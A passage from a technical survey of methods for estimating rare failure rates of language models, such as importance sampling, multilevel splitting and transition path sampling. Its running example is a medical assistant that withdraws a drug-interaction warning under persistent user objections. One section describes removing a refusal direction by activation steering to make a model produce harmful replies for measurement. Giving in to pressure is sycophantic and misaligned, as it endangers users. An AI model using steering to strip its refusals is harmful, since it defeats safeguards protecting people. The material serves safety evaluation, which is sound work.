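and each conversation without a failure counts as zero. In 1,000 new conversations, the tester expects 512 failures. Adding their weights and dividing by 1,000 gives

512 × 0.00000195 / 1,000 ≈ 0.000001,

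which is the true failure probability. A real sample might contain 490 or 530 failures, and the estimate would be about 4% too low or too high. The relative error with 1,000 conversations is about 3%. Direct sampling would need about a billion conversations for the same precision.

The assistant's own probabilities cancel out of the weight because it replies the same way whether the messages come from the user model or from the frozen policy. If the assistant gave in to the third objection only half the time, the tester would see about half as many failures, and the estimate would correctly fall to 0.0000005.

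A frozen policy for real conversations needs rules that apply to any reply, such as "if the assistant has repeated its warning, object again with probability 0.8". It can't simply follow the tree, because the assistant will word its first reply differently from the stored one, and the tree has no branch for the new wording. The tester must also compute the probability of each message under both the policy and the user model, which is simple if the user chooses from a fixed list of messages and much harder with free text. Finally, the policy must give a nonzero probability to every message that could lead to a failure, or the estimate will leave those failures out.

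The estimate needs 1,000 new conversations instead of the 10,000 from the search because the upper-confidence rule doesn't choose messages at random. Given the results so far, it picks one message with certainty, so there is no probability such as 0.8 to put in the weight. The frozen policy's probabilities don't apply to those 10,000 conversations either, because the search chose them before the policy existed.

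Using the same conversations to choose the policy and estimate the failure rate also treats lucky results as typical. Suppose the search has ten possible final objections and the assistant gives in to each of them 10% of the time. If the search stores one reply to each, on average one of the ten will show a failure. The search then keeps returning to that objection and getting the same stored reply, so the assistant appears to give in every time. Weights calculated from those visits would make the objection look ten times as effective as it would be in new conversations.

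A tester could avoid part of this problem by choosing messages at random during the search, recording the probability of each choice at the time, generating a new reply at every visit and fixing the number of iterations in advance. Each conversation would then have a valid weight, even though the probabilities changed during the search. A standard tree search doesn't choose messages at random, record probabilities or generate a new reply at every visit, and testers often stop it once they have found enough failures.

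## Importance sampling over conversations

Drawing new conversations from the frozen policy built from a tree search and weighting the failures is importance sampling, with the policy as the proposal distribution. A tester could instead use, for example, a trained adversary, a simulated user with different habits, or a deliberately worsened copy of the assistant. The choice of proposal determines how many conversations the estimate needs and whether the tester needs access to the model's own probabilities.

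### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Write τ for a dialogue trajectory, p(τ) for its probability under the distribution of interest and q(τ) for its probability under the proposal. Let I(τ) equal 1 if the trajectory is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The tester draws N trajectories from q and calculates

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(τ) × I(τ), where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ).

To find the average value of one term, multiply it by the probability of drawing that trajectory and add up over all trajectories:

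Σ q(τ) × [p(τ) / q(τ)] × I(τ) = Σ p(τ) × I(τ) = m.

The factor q(τ) cancels and leaves the true failure probability m. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests is correct. This requires q to give a nonzero probability to every failure that p can produce. q can leave out conversations without failures, because they count as zero.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single test. Its relative error is

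e = √( (S − 1) / N ), where S = (1/m²) × Σ p(τ)² / q(τ), summed over failures only.

In direct sampling q equals p, so S is 1/m and the formula is the same as before. S reaches its minimum of 1 when q is p restricted to failures, with q(τ) = p(τ)/m for each failure τ. Every draw is then a failure with weight m, so a single conversation gives m exactly. O'Kelly and colleagues explain that nobody can use this ideal proposal because writing it down requires m, the number the tester is trying to find.

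If a real proposal produces failures with probability Q, S is at least 1/Q, and it equals 1/Q only if all failures have the same weight. A proposal that fails half the time with equal weights needs 100 conversations for a relative error of 10%. A proposal with the same failure rate but widely varying weights could need thousands or millions, so a proposal that produces many failures isn't necessarily a good one.

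### Learning a proposal for highway traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues tried to approximate the ideal proposal distribution for testing a self-driving car. In their simulation, the car shares about 2 km of a Californian highway with five other vehicles. Random draws set the starting positions, angles and speeds, and the 404 neural network weights that control how the other drivers behave. The researchers fitted the distribution of those weights to recorded traffic. A dangerous event occurs when the time to collision falls below a threshold.

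They used the cross-entropy method, which improves a proposal in rounds:

1. Draw several thousand simulations from the current proposal.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%.
3. Weight each of these by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability under the current proposal.
4. Adjust the proposal to make the weighted simulations more probable, then start again.

The weights in the third step favour dangerous situations that normal traffic could plausibly produce. After the last round, the researchers stopped updating the proposal and drew new simulations from it for the estimate. Under the learned proposal, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

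The table shows their estimates for a car that steers by laser measurements, in events per million simulations, with standard errors.

| Event | Direct sampling, 1.3 million simulations | Direct sampling, 100,000 | Learned proposal, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Second rarest | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| Third rarest | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
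| Most common | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The learned proposal halved the standard error for the second-rarest event and made no difference for the most common one. Across their experiments, O'Kelly and colleagues report finding 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with direct sampling.

These figures leave out the simulations used to learn the proposal. For the car in the table, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, or 500,000 in all. Direct sampling with the 600,000 simulations used for learning and estimation combined would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million for the rarest event, half that of the learned proposal. For a second car, which steers by camera images, learning took only 20 rounds of 1,000. With 50,000 further simulations, the standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with 46 for direct sampling, so learning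 the proposal was worthwhile for that car.

The speed-up is modest partly because the researchers kept the proposal close to normal traffic. For example, they allowed the average of each driver-model weight to move by at most 0.01. With about 500 random quantities in each simulation, larger changes would have made the importance weights numerically unstable.

O'Kelly and colleagues choose all the random quantities at the start of a simulation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a proposal that draws a new disturbance at each step. A neural network takes the current state of the simulation as input and outputs the mean and spread of the distribution for the next disturbance. In simulations of a diving F-16, the network learned to add errors to the measured roll angle just before the automatic controller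 would start to pull up. The controller then spent longer levelling the wings, and more simulations ended with the aircraft hitting the ground.

The study compared this method with a cross-entropy method that uses the same disturbance distribution at every step. The four test problems had 20 to 200 steps and failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 simulations per estimate, the state-dependent proposal's estimates were on average between 5% too low and 6% too high, while the simpler method's were between 54% too low and 63% too high.

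### Making a language model less safe

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a language model's replies to a fixed user request, using an "unsafe" version of the model as the proposal. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those replies, the original's probability of a harmful reply is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

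Activation steering produces the unsafe version by changing the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. The difference between the model's average internal values on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Steering removes part of that direction from the model's internal values at every layer, without retraining. Removing more of it produces more harmful replies, but also replies that the original model would almost never write, so the importance weights vary more.

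Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original model. Mixing draws each token from a blend of the original and unsafe models' probabilities. If the original has a 10% share in the blend, no token can have a weight above 10. With switching, the unsafe model writes only the first part of a reply and the original writes the rest. This suits refusals, because a model that has begun to comply may well continue. The tokens after the switch have the same probability under both distributions, so they cancel out of the weight.

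Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method. They generate replies with many random combinations of settings and weight the harmful ones by how probable they are under the original model. They then select the combination that would make those weighted replies most probable. They can score a new combination by calculating how probable it would make the existing replies, without generating new ones. They select the settings using 10% of the requests and apply them to all of the requests.

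The main test covered the five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal replies with a brute-force estimate from 10,000 ordinary replies. The two estimates agreed closely for most requests. They report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 replies. For every model, the selected settings also gave a smaller error than the other steering strengths they tried.

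A second test, closer to the medical example, measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination in two of the models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

The main comparison excludes every request whose brute-force estimate was zero. Judging by the repeated-sampling results, that removes about 0.5% of requests for Llama-3.2-1B but 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison is therefore most informative about failures that direct sampling could already find, and least informative about the safest models. Phi-4's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request is far too small for 10,000 replies to confirm.

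The exclusion also distorts the comparison near its lower limit. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 will usually drop out, and if it stays in, its brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. Some disagreements at low probabilities may therefore come from errors in the brute-force estimate rather than the importance sampling estimate.

### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton had earlier used importance sampling to find rare inputs instead of rare replies, in models with one, two or four layers. For each of eight input distributions, they picked 256 target tokens and estimated how often a random input would lead the model to output each one. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, so few that direct sampling would probably not find even one example.

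They tested two proposals. The first changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how strongly, on average, that token pushes the model towards the target. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs and spends more time on those that favour the target, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

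Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values without looking for examples. But extrapolation can work where importance sampling cannot. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

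Many estimates in this comparison were zero, which the scoring formula cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's results using the known true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that nobody has those probabilities for a deployed model. It repeated the benchmark without rescaling and found that both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

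*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a newer study of rare inputs, uses the cross-entropy method on benchmarks that models have almost solved. The method learns which questions a model is most likely to get wrong, samples them more often, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. The paper reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates near 0.1% to 0.01%. Direct sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions for that precision.

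Wu and Hilton note that any method for attacking a model can supply a proposal, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. With ASTPrompter's adversary, the tester could calculate how likely the adversary was to write each message, because it is a language model with known token probabilities. To complete the ratio, the tester would still need a user model that gives the probability of the same messages in ordinary use.

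### Which probabilities cancel

Angell and colleagues propose a formula for conversations of several turns but do not test it. A simulated user writes the messages, the unsafe version of the model writes the replies, and each failure receives the weight

w = [p_model(a₁ | u₁) / q_model(a₁ | u₁)] × … × [p_model(aₙ | everything before it) / q_model(aₙ | everything before it)].

The user's probabilities are missing because they cancel. The simulated user follows the same rules in both distributions, so each user message has the same probability given what came before it. The altered replies lead to different user messages, but the weights on the replies already correct for that.

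A tester can also leave the assistant alone and change the user. For a conversation of two turns, ignoring the user's decision to leave, the weight is then

w = [p_user(u₁) × p_model(a₁ | u₁) × p_user(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × p_model(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂)] / [q_user(u₁) × p_model(a₁ | u₁) × q_user(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × p_model(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂)].

Both of the model's factors appear above and below the line, so the weight reduces to

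w = [p_user(u₁) / q_user(u₁)] × [p_user(u₂ | u₁, a₁) / q_user(u₂ | u₁, a₁)].

The same cancellation occurs in the aircraft and driving simulations with state-dependent proposals, where only the disturbances remain in the weight.

| What the proposal changes | What remains in the weight | What the tester must be able to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | Ratios for the replies | Token probabilities of the original and altered models |
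| The user's messages | Ratios for the messages and for leaving | Probabilities under the user model and the proposal |
| Both | Both sets of ratios | All of these |

Changing only the user's messages therefore works for a model behind an ordinary chat interface, because the tester never has to know how probable a reply was. The probabilities of hidden reasoning and random tool results also cancel, since the system produces them in the same way whichever distribution the user's messages come from. But if the provider updates the model during the test, or the tester changes the model's instructions or sampling settings, the estimate no longer applies to the original system.

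If a language model plays the user, the tester needs its token probabilities to compute the importance weight. These are available for an open-weight simulator such as UserLM-8b but not for many commercial models. The tester can avoid this requirement by splitting each message into two steps. The simulation first draws a type of message, such as "object again" or "accept the warning", from a short list with known probabilities. A language model then writes a message of that type. If the proposal changes only the probabilities on the list, the probabilities of the wording cancel, and the weight for each message is the original probability of its type divided by the probability under the proposal.

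Some other estimation methods also need only ordinary access. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define a distribution over prompts and estimate failure probabilities for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from prompts and replies alone. They stress that the results depend on that distribution and do not show how common the failures are in deployment. Weights calculated from an invented user model have the same limitation.

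### The medical assistant with a different mix of users

In the "persistent minority" model, one user in 100 asks a question that leads to a warning, one in 100 of those users keeps objecting, and the assistant gives in to one in ten of the objectors. Suppose a proposal raises the share of such questions to 90% and the share of persistent objectors among those users to 50%. It leaves the assistant unchanged. About 4.5% of the simulated conversations will fail, each with the weight

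(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.00022.

Multiplying 4.5% by this weight gives the correct rate, one in 100,000. Estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 2,100 conversations instead of 10 million.

Better user proposals can't reduce this number much further. Even if every simulated user were a persistent objector, the estimate would still need 900 conversations. If the assistant gave in to only one persistent objector in 10,000, the estimate would need about a million. To do better with importance sampling, the tester would also have to change how the assistant's replies are sampled, which requires the model's token probabilities.

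The weights also change the effect of a judge's mistakes. In this proposal, a conversation about something other than medicines has a weight of 9.9, because such conversations are much more common in ordinary use than in the test. If the judge wrongly flagged one of them in a test of 2,000, the estimate would rise by about 0.005, or 500 times the true failure probability. The test would include about 200 such conversations, so a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have an 18% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. People should therefore check the flagged conversations with the largest weights first.

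### How weights degrade with length

The example above changes two choices, each made once per conversation. Changing what the user does at every turn multiplies the weight by another factor each time, so the weights soon vary widely between conversations.

Suppose a user objects with probability 30% at each turn, independently of everything before, and the proposal raises this to 64%. An objection then has a weight of 0.30/0.64, or 0.47, and any other message has a weight of 0.70/0.36, or 1.94. The average weight is exactly 1, as it must be. The average squared weight is

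0.64 × 0.47² + 0.36 × 1.94² ≈ 1.5.

When turns are independent, the average squared weight of a whole conversation is the product of the average squared weights of its turns. Dividing the number of conversations by this product gives roughly the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted conversations that would carry as much information. Testers can calculate it from the sampled weights w as (Σw)² / Σw². *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* reports it beside each estimate in its comparison of methods.

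| Turns with a changed user | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6,667 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1,317 |
| 10 | 58 | 173 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3 |

After 20 turns, the typical weight (the geometric mean) is about 0.007, although the average is 1. A few conversations with very large weights raise the average to 1, and a modest sample may contain none of them.

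This calculation uses the weights of all conversations, but the estimate uses only those of the failures, so the calculation can be a poor guide to the estimate's accuracy. The frozen policy in the tree search example raised the probability of a critical objection from 1% to 80% on three turns. Its average squared weight over all conversations is about 118, which would give 1,000 conversations an effective sample size of eight or nine. Yet the relative error was only 3%, because every failure followed the same path and had the same weight. The conversations with very large weights didn't fail, so they counted as zero in the estimate.

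The full penalty applies when the changed turns are unrelated to the failure. If the assistant withdraws its warning because of one confusing question at turn four, extra objections at other turns only add noise to the weight. A tester who doesn't know what causes the failure is likely to change many such turns. The effective sample size is therefore worth calculating for the failures alone as well as for the whole sample.

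The problem is worse when the proposal changes the replies, because every token contributes a factor to the weight. As an invented example, suppose the average squared factor is only 1.01 per token and the factors are independent. For a conversation with ten replies of 200 tokens each, the average squared weight is then 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. If the unsafe version writes only the first 20 tokens of each reply and the original model writes the rest, the average falls to about seven. Angell and colleagues' switching point may therefore matter even more in conversations than in the single replies they tested.

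A proposal can do very badly in many dimensions. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) fitted proposals to five engineering problems with 40 to 202 random inputs. Ordinary Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped distributions, gave estimates almost 100% too low on all five when fitted with the cross-entropy method. A version that describes the inputs mainly through eight directions of variation was within 3% on average on four of the problems. Its estimate was 49% too low on the fifth, an F-16 problem with 202 inputs.

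### Keeping the weights under control

The simplest remedy is to change fewer turns. Three changed turns in a 20-turn conversation give an average squared weight of about 3.4 instead of 3,325, but failures remain rarer. If the assistant gives in only after nine objections in a row, the 30% user produces that sequence about once in 50,000 conversations. Raising the chance of an objection to 90% on three of the nine turns increases this to about once in 1,900, which may still be too rare. In that case, it is better to use a user model with persistent user types, as in the medical example. The proposal can then make a whole type more common while adding only one factor to the weight.

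Another remedy is to let the proposal depend on the conversation so far, as the F-16 proposal depends on the aircraft's state. For the medical assistant, the simulated user could follow the ordinary user model until the assistant gives a warning, then object more often. The proposal could raise the chance of an objection further when a reply starts to play down the interaction. Every turn on which the simulated user follows the ordinary model has a factor of exactly 1. The proposal can use anything in the transcript, but it must give definite probabilities for the next message.

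The tester should also stop multiplying factors into the weight once the outcome is certain, which in the medical example is when the assistant first withdraws its warning. Given the conversation up to that point, the later factors average 1 under the proposal, so leaving them out removes their noise without changing the average estimate. For a failure at turn five of a 20-turn conversation, the average squared weight in the example is 7.6 instead of 3,325. The simulation can also end there, so the remaining replies don't have to be generated. This wouldn't work if a failure required the warning to be missing at the end of the conversation, since the assistant could still restore it.

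Mixing the proposal with the ordinary user model can limit the damage from a poor proposal. The tester draws one conversation in ten from the ordinary user model and nine from the proposal, and calculates every weight using the conversation's probability under the mixture. That probability is at least a tenth of p(τ), so no weight can exceed 10. In the worst case, the estimate then needs about ten times as many conversations as direct sampling. Angell and colleagues instead mix at every token, which limits each token's weight to 10 if the original model has a 10% share. These weights multiply, so the limit for a 100-token reply is 10¹⁰⁰, and token-by-token mixing alone gives no useful guarantee for long replies.

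## Splitting and Markov chain methods

Two other methods don't require the tester to design a proposal distribution, and they let the user model and the assistant write every message as they normally would. In multilevel splitting, the tester copies the conversations that come closest to failure and continues each copy separately. In transition path sampling, the tester repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest.

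### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Splitting breaks a rare failure into several steps that are each fairly common. The idea is old. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses a form of it in statistics, cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. López and Azarbahram (2026) describe the simplest version in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* and apply it to failures in wireless networks.

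For conversations, the tester needs a score for how close a conversation is to failure, and a series of levels on that score. The tester starts M conversations and runs each one until it reaches the first level or ends. Those that reach the level are saved at that point. The tester then draws M starting points at random from the saved transcripts, with repeats, and continues each one independently towards the second level. The same steps follow at every level up to failure. If S₁ conversations reach the first level, S₂ the second and so on, the estimate is the product of the pass rates:

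estimate = (S₁ / M) × (S₂ / M) × … × (S_K / M).

Suppose the medical assistant's failure has five levels, and 10% of conversations pass each one. These rates are invented.

| Level | What has happened | Conversations run | Conversations that pass | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks about taking two medicines | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Assistant warns of an interaction | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
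| 3 | User disputes the warning | 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Assistant plays down the interaction | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | Assistant withdraws the warning | 1,000 | 100 | 0.00001 |

López and Azarbahram approximate the squared relative error by summing (1 − p) / (pM) over the levels, where p is a level's pass rate. Each level here contributes 0.009. The total is 0.045, and its square root gives a relative error of about 21%. The approximation assumes the levels are independent. With 5,000 directly sampled conversations, the tester would expect 0.05 failures, and would need about 2.2 million conversations to reach the same 21% relative error.

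Spacing the levels too far apart makes the estimate less precise. With only two levels and 2,500 conversations for each, about eight conversations would pass each level and the relative error would rise to 50%. If the levels are even further apart, there may be no conversations left to copy.

For a relative error of 10%, splitting would need about 22,500 partial conversations, roughly ten times as many as the user proposal in the previous section. But the tester doesn't have to know the probability of any message or reply. They only need to be able to stop a conversation, save it and continue it several times with fresh randomness, which is usually possible with a hosted model.

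### What the score must measure

The ideal score is the probability that a conversation will end in failure, given everything so far. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this score equals the overall failure probability, so anyone who could compute it would not need to estimate that probability. In practice, the score only has to distinguish partial conversations that are more likely to end in failure from those that are less likely to.

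The obvious choice is a judge's score, which measures how bad the text already is and so may show little early in a text. Liu and colleagues used a variant of splitting called weighted ensemble sampling to test how much this matters. They pause generation at fixed points, sort the partial texts into groups, and give each group about the same number of continuations. They weight the continuations so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

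In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The last column shows how many samples direct sampling would need for every sample the method needs.

| How the partial texts were grouped | Estimates of zero | Final texts that were toxic | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
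| By toxicity score | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal values, then by toxicity score | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity score alone filled the sample with failures but was less efficient than direct sampling. The best version in the table was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Its average estimate over repeated runs was within 5% of the reference value, but the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was about 1.6 times the true probability.

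The best version also needs access to the model's internal values, which testers of hosted models don't have. Liu and colleagues also tried both versions on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Across three categories of harm, the average estimates were off by 32% to 61% with the judge's score alone and by 14% to 26% with internal values added. These failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so direct sampling could measure them too. In the two categories where failures were more common, the estimates that used internal values varied at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would with the same number of replies.

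Testers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, estimates from their versions with internal values stayed within about 3% of the reference values. Two proposal-based methods, with their samples reused in the same way, gave estimates that were up to about 60% too low.

Splitting does no better than direct sampling when failures are sudden. For example, the assistant might repeat its warning firmly until one reply in which it gives in completely, and the judge's score jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top. If this happens in one conversation in 100,000, usually none of the first 1,000 conversations will reach even the first level, so there will be none to copy.

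Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. A tester can tell whether the data are gone, but no natural score measures how close the agent is to deleting them. A tester could train a model to predict the failure from partial transcripts, but that would require examples of the failure.

Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by studying behaviours with a natural scale, such as the length of a reply. They generate each prompt from a list of random numbers. At each level, they make small random changes to the numbers behind each surviving prompt and keep the new prompt only if its reply still reaches that level. The changes are necessary because their models always choose the most probable token, so an identical prompt would produce the same reply. Engineers call this form of splitting subset simulation.

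### Cutting and regrowing a text

Repeatedly making a random change and then accepting or rejecting it produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. Transition path sampling, which physicists developed to study rare events such as molecules rearranging themselves, builds a Markov chain of whole trajectories. *An Always-Accepting Algorithm for Transition Path Sampling* (2026) describes the usual step, which is to pick a random point on an existing trajectory and simulate a new one from there. The method needs no score for progress, but each step requires a new simulation, which the tester may have to reject.

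Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted the method to text and added a score that steers the chain towards rare outputs:

1. Start with a text that the model has written.
2. Choose a random cut point, keep everything before it, and let the model write the rest again.
3. Accept the new text if its score is at least as high. If the score is lower by d, accept it with probability e^(−bd), where b is the strength of the bias.
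4. After a rejection, count the old text again. Then return to step 2.

With b = 1, the chain has a 14% chance of accepting a text that scores two points lower than the current one, and with b = 0 it accepts every text. After enough steps, each text x appears with a probability proportional to p(x) × e^(b × score). Because the model writes the new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the method needs only the model's text output.

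### The rarest texts of a story-writing model

Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and had it write the next 100 tokens. They then measured the continuation's log-probability and its automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. An index of 1 corresponds to age five or six and 14 to a university student, so a high value is a kind of failure for this model.

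For each score, Dorman and colleagues ran chains at ten strengths of bias towards high values and ten towards low values. Each chain moved gradually from weak to strong bias and spent 40,000 steps at each strength. They discarded the first 10% of the steps. They also discarded all the texts from any strength at which parallel chains still disagreed according to the Gelman-Rubin statistic, a standard check.

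They combined the remaining texts with 200,000 directly sampled ones using a method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. A biased run with strength b_k produces a text x more often than the original model does, by a factor of e^(b_k × score) / Z_k. Here Z_k is the average of e^(b_k × score) under the original model. If run k contributes N_k texts, each text in the combined sample gets the weight

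weight(x) = 1 / Σₖ [ N_k × e^(b_k × score of x) / Z_k ].

Adding the weights of all texts in a score range gives the probability of that range. The Z values are unknown at first, but they can be estimated from the same weighted texts, so a program can solve for all the Z values together. This works only if neighbouring runs produce some texts with similar scores.

For comparison, Dorman and colleagues sampled 4.2 million texts directly, using about the same number of tokens, just over 400 million. A direct sample of that size will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 4.2 million, and many score ranges in the tails were empty. The combined runs filled those ranges and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower. For readability, the direct sample reached roughly the limits of the values in the training stories, while the chains went well beyond them.

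The 96% confidence intervals came from repeating the whole calculation 100 times with chains drawn at random from the originals. Relative to the estimates, the intervals in the tails were much narrower than those from direct sampling. But these intervals measure how much the chains differ from each other and leave out any error the chains share. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Direct sampling couldn't confirm this, because it found almost nothing in the far tails.

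Among the rare texts the chains produced, many of the hardest to read were highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave these repetitive texts surprisingly high probabilities.

### Shared ancestors, stuck chains and moving levels

Copies in multilevel splitting share the early part of their conversation. In the five-level example, the 100 final failures would descend from only about 31 of the 100 conversations that passed the first level, even if every copy had the same chance of success. Treating them as 100 independent failures would understate the relative error as 10% instead of 21%.

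The true error can be much larger if copies have different chances. Suppose that, on average, only one of the 100 conversations that pass the first level involves a user who could ever make the assistant give in. Then 37% of tests would include no such user and would give an estimate of zero. Running the whole test several times shows how much the estimate varies. But Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a study of vehicle testing methods, that splitting can underestimate a failure probability without visible sign. Subset simulation has a similar weakness because, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), its Markov chain steps produce dependent samples.

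A chain in transition path sampling may never leave one failure mode. Suppose a chain accepts only failures and has found a ten-turn conversation in which the user claims at the start to be a nurse. To reach a failure with a different opening, the chain has to cut at the first turn, which happens in one step in ten, and the entirely new conversation must then fail, which happens once in 100,000 times. This would take about a million steps. Dorman and colleagues saw strongly biased chains get stuck in repetitive text. They suggest running chains with different strengths of bias side by side and letting them exchange texts, so that stuck chains can move on.

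Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' method on events with known probabilities, such as GPT-2 Small writing a particular token somewhere in a ten-token text. The method estimated 0.00060 for an event with probability 0.00062, and 0.000007 for one with probability 0.000011. For three rarer events, with probabilities between about two in a million and one in 100 million, the chains never produced the event, so the estimates were zero. They warn that chains can pass the Gelman-Rubin check and still miss the event, since chains that all miss it agree with each other. Part of the failure may come from weak bias settings. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every event without tuning, and these made the most common event less than twice as frequent as in ordinary sampling.

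Many testers set the levels from the sample, for example by placing each level where the top 10% of conversations begin. This prevents a level that no conversation reaches, but it biases the estimate because testers use the same conversations to set the level and to estimate its pass rate. If a tester sets the level at the highest of ten scores, a new conversation reaches it with an average probability of one in 11, not one in ten. Over five levels, the estimate would be about 60% too high. If each level were set at the 100th highest of 1,000 scores, the estimate would be only about 0.5% too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which applies this adaptive form of splitting to a model's internal values, notes that the method is unbiased only in an idealised version.

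Coarse scores cause a larger error. If a judge uses a five-point scale, 30% of the conversations might tie at the cut-off, and recording a 10% pass rate would make the estimate three times too low at that level alone. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing the levels in a trial run and then estimating the pass rates with new conversations.

### Conversations in which users react

Liu et al., Dorman et al. and Eshra et al. all studied single prompts. In a conversation, the natural place to copy or cut is between turns. A saved conversation has to include the transcript, any hidden instructions for the simulated user, such as "you are a nurse and will not back down", and any data that a tool has changed, such as a patient's record. Every copy needs its own version of the instructions and data.

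Hidden user traits can make splitting fail in the same way as sudden failures. In the "persistent minority" model, if the simulation decides who is persistent before the first message, an average of only 0.1 in 1,000 conversations will have both a persistent user and a warning. Copying the other warned conversations only produces more users who accept the warning. But persistence has no effect before the warning, so the simulation can decide it afterwards, separately for each copy. About ten of 1,000 copies will then have persistent users, and the tester can copy those again. The "brief doubt" model doesn't need this adjustment, because users make a fresh choice each time about whether to object, and each objection can serve as a level that 30% of conversations pass.

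Transition path sampling has to regenerate both sides of the conversation. If the assistant's third reply changes, the chain can't keep the user's old fourth message. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, which would let early passages change while the ending stays the same. To apply this to conversations, the tester would need the probability of the later replies given the new middle, which many providers of hosted models don't supply.

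Conversations also vary in length because users leave at different points. Dorman and colleagues' texts all had the same length, but their general acceptance rule includes the old length divided by the new one. If the chain cuts between turns, replacing a four-turn conversation with an eight-turn one halves the acceptance ratio. Without this correction, the chain would produce too many long conversations.

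Copying can also multiply a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge mistakenly treats "ask your pharmacist" as a withdrawn warning, and one early conversation leads the assistant to use that phrase often. Dozens of the final "failures" could then descend from that conversation and be flagged because of the same mistake. Reviewers should therefore read flagged conversations from as many different ancestors as possible.

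## Missed failure modes and undetected underestimates

Importance sampling is unbiased over many repeated tests, but a developer usually runs only one. If nearly every test gives an underestimate and a very rare one gives an enormous overestimate, the average is still correct, but the developer will almost certainly get an underestimate. This can happen when failures fall into separate groups, called failure modes, and the proposal produces failures from only some of them.

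### A failure region with two sides

Arief and colleagues prove this for a simple system. Its only input is a random number X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if X is at or above a threshold γ, or at or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the upper region, so the proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ.

With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, failure means X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −3.6. The upper region has a probability of 0.000032 and the lower one 0.000159, so the true failure probability is 0.000191. About half the draws from the proposal land in the upper region, but only about one in 70 trillion lands in the lower region. A draw x has the weight e^(8 − 4x), which is 0.0003 at x = 4 and about 5 billion at x = −3.6.

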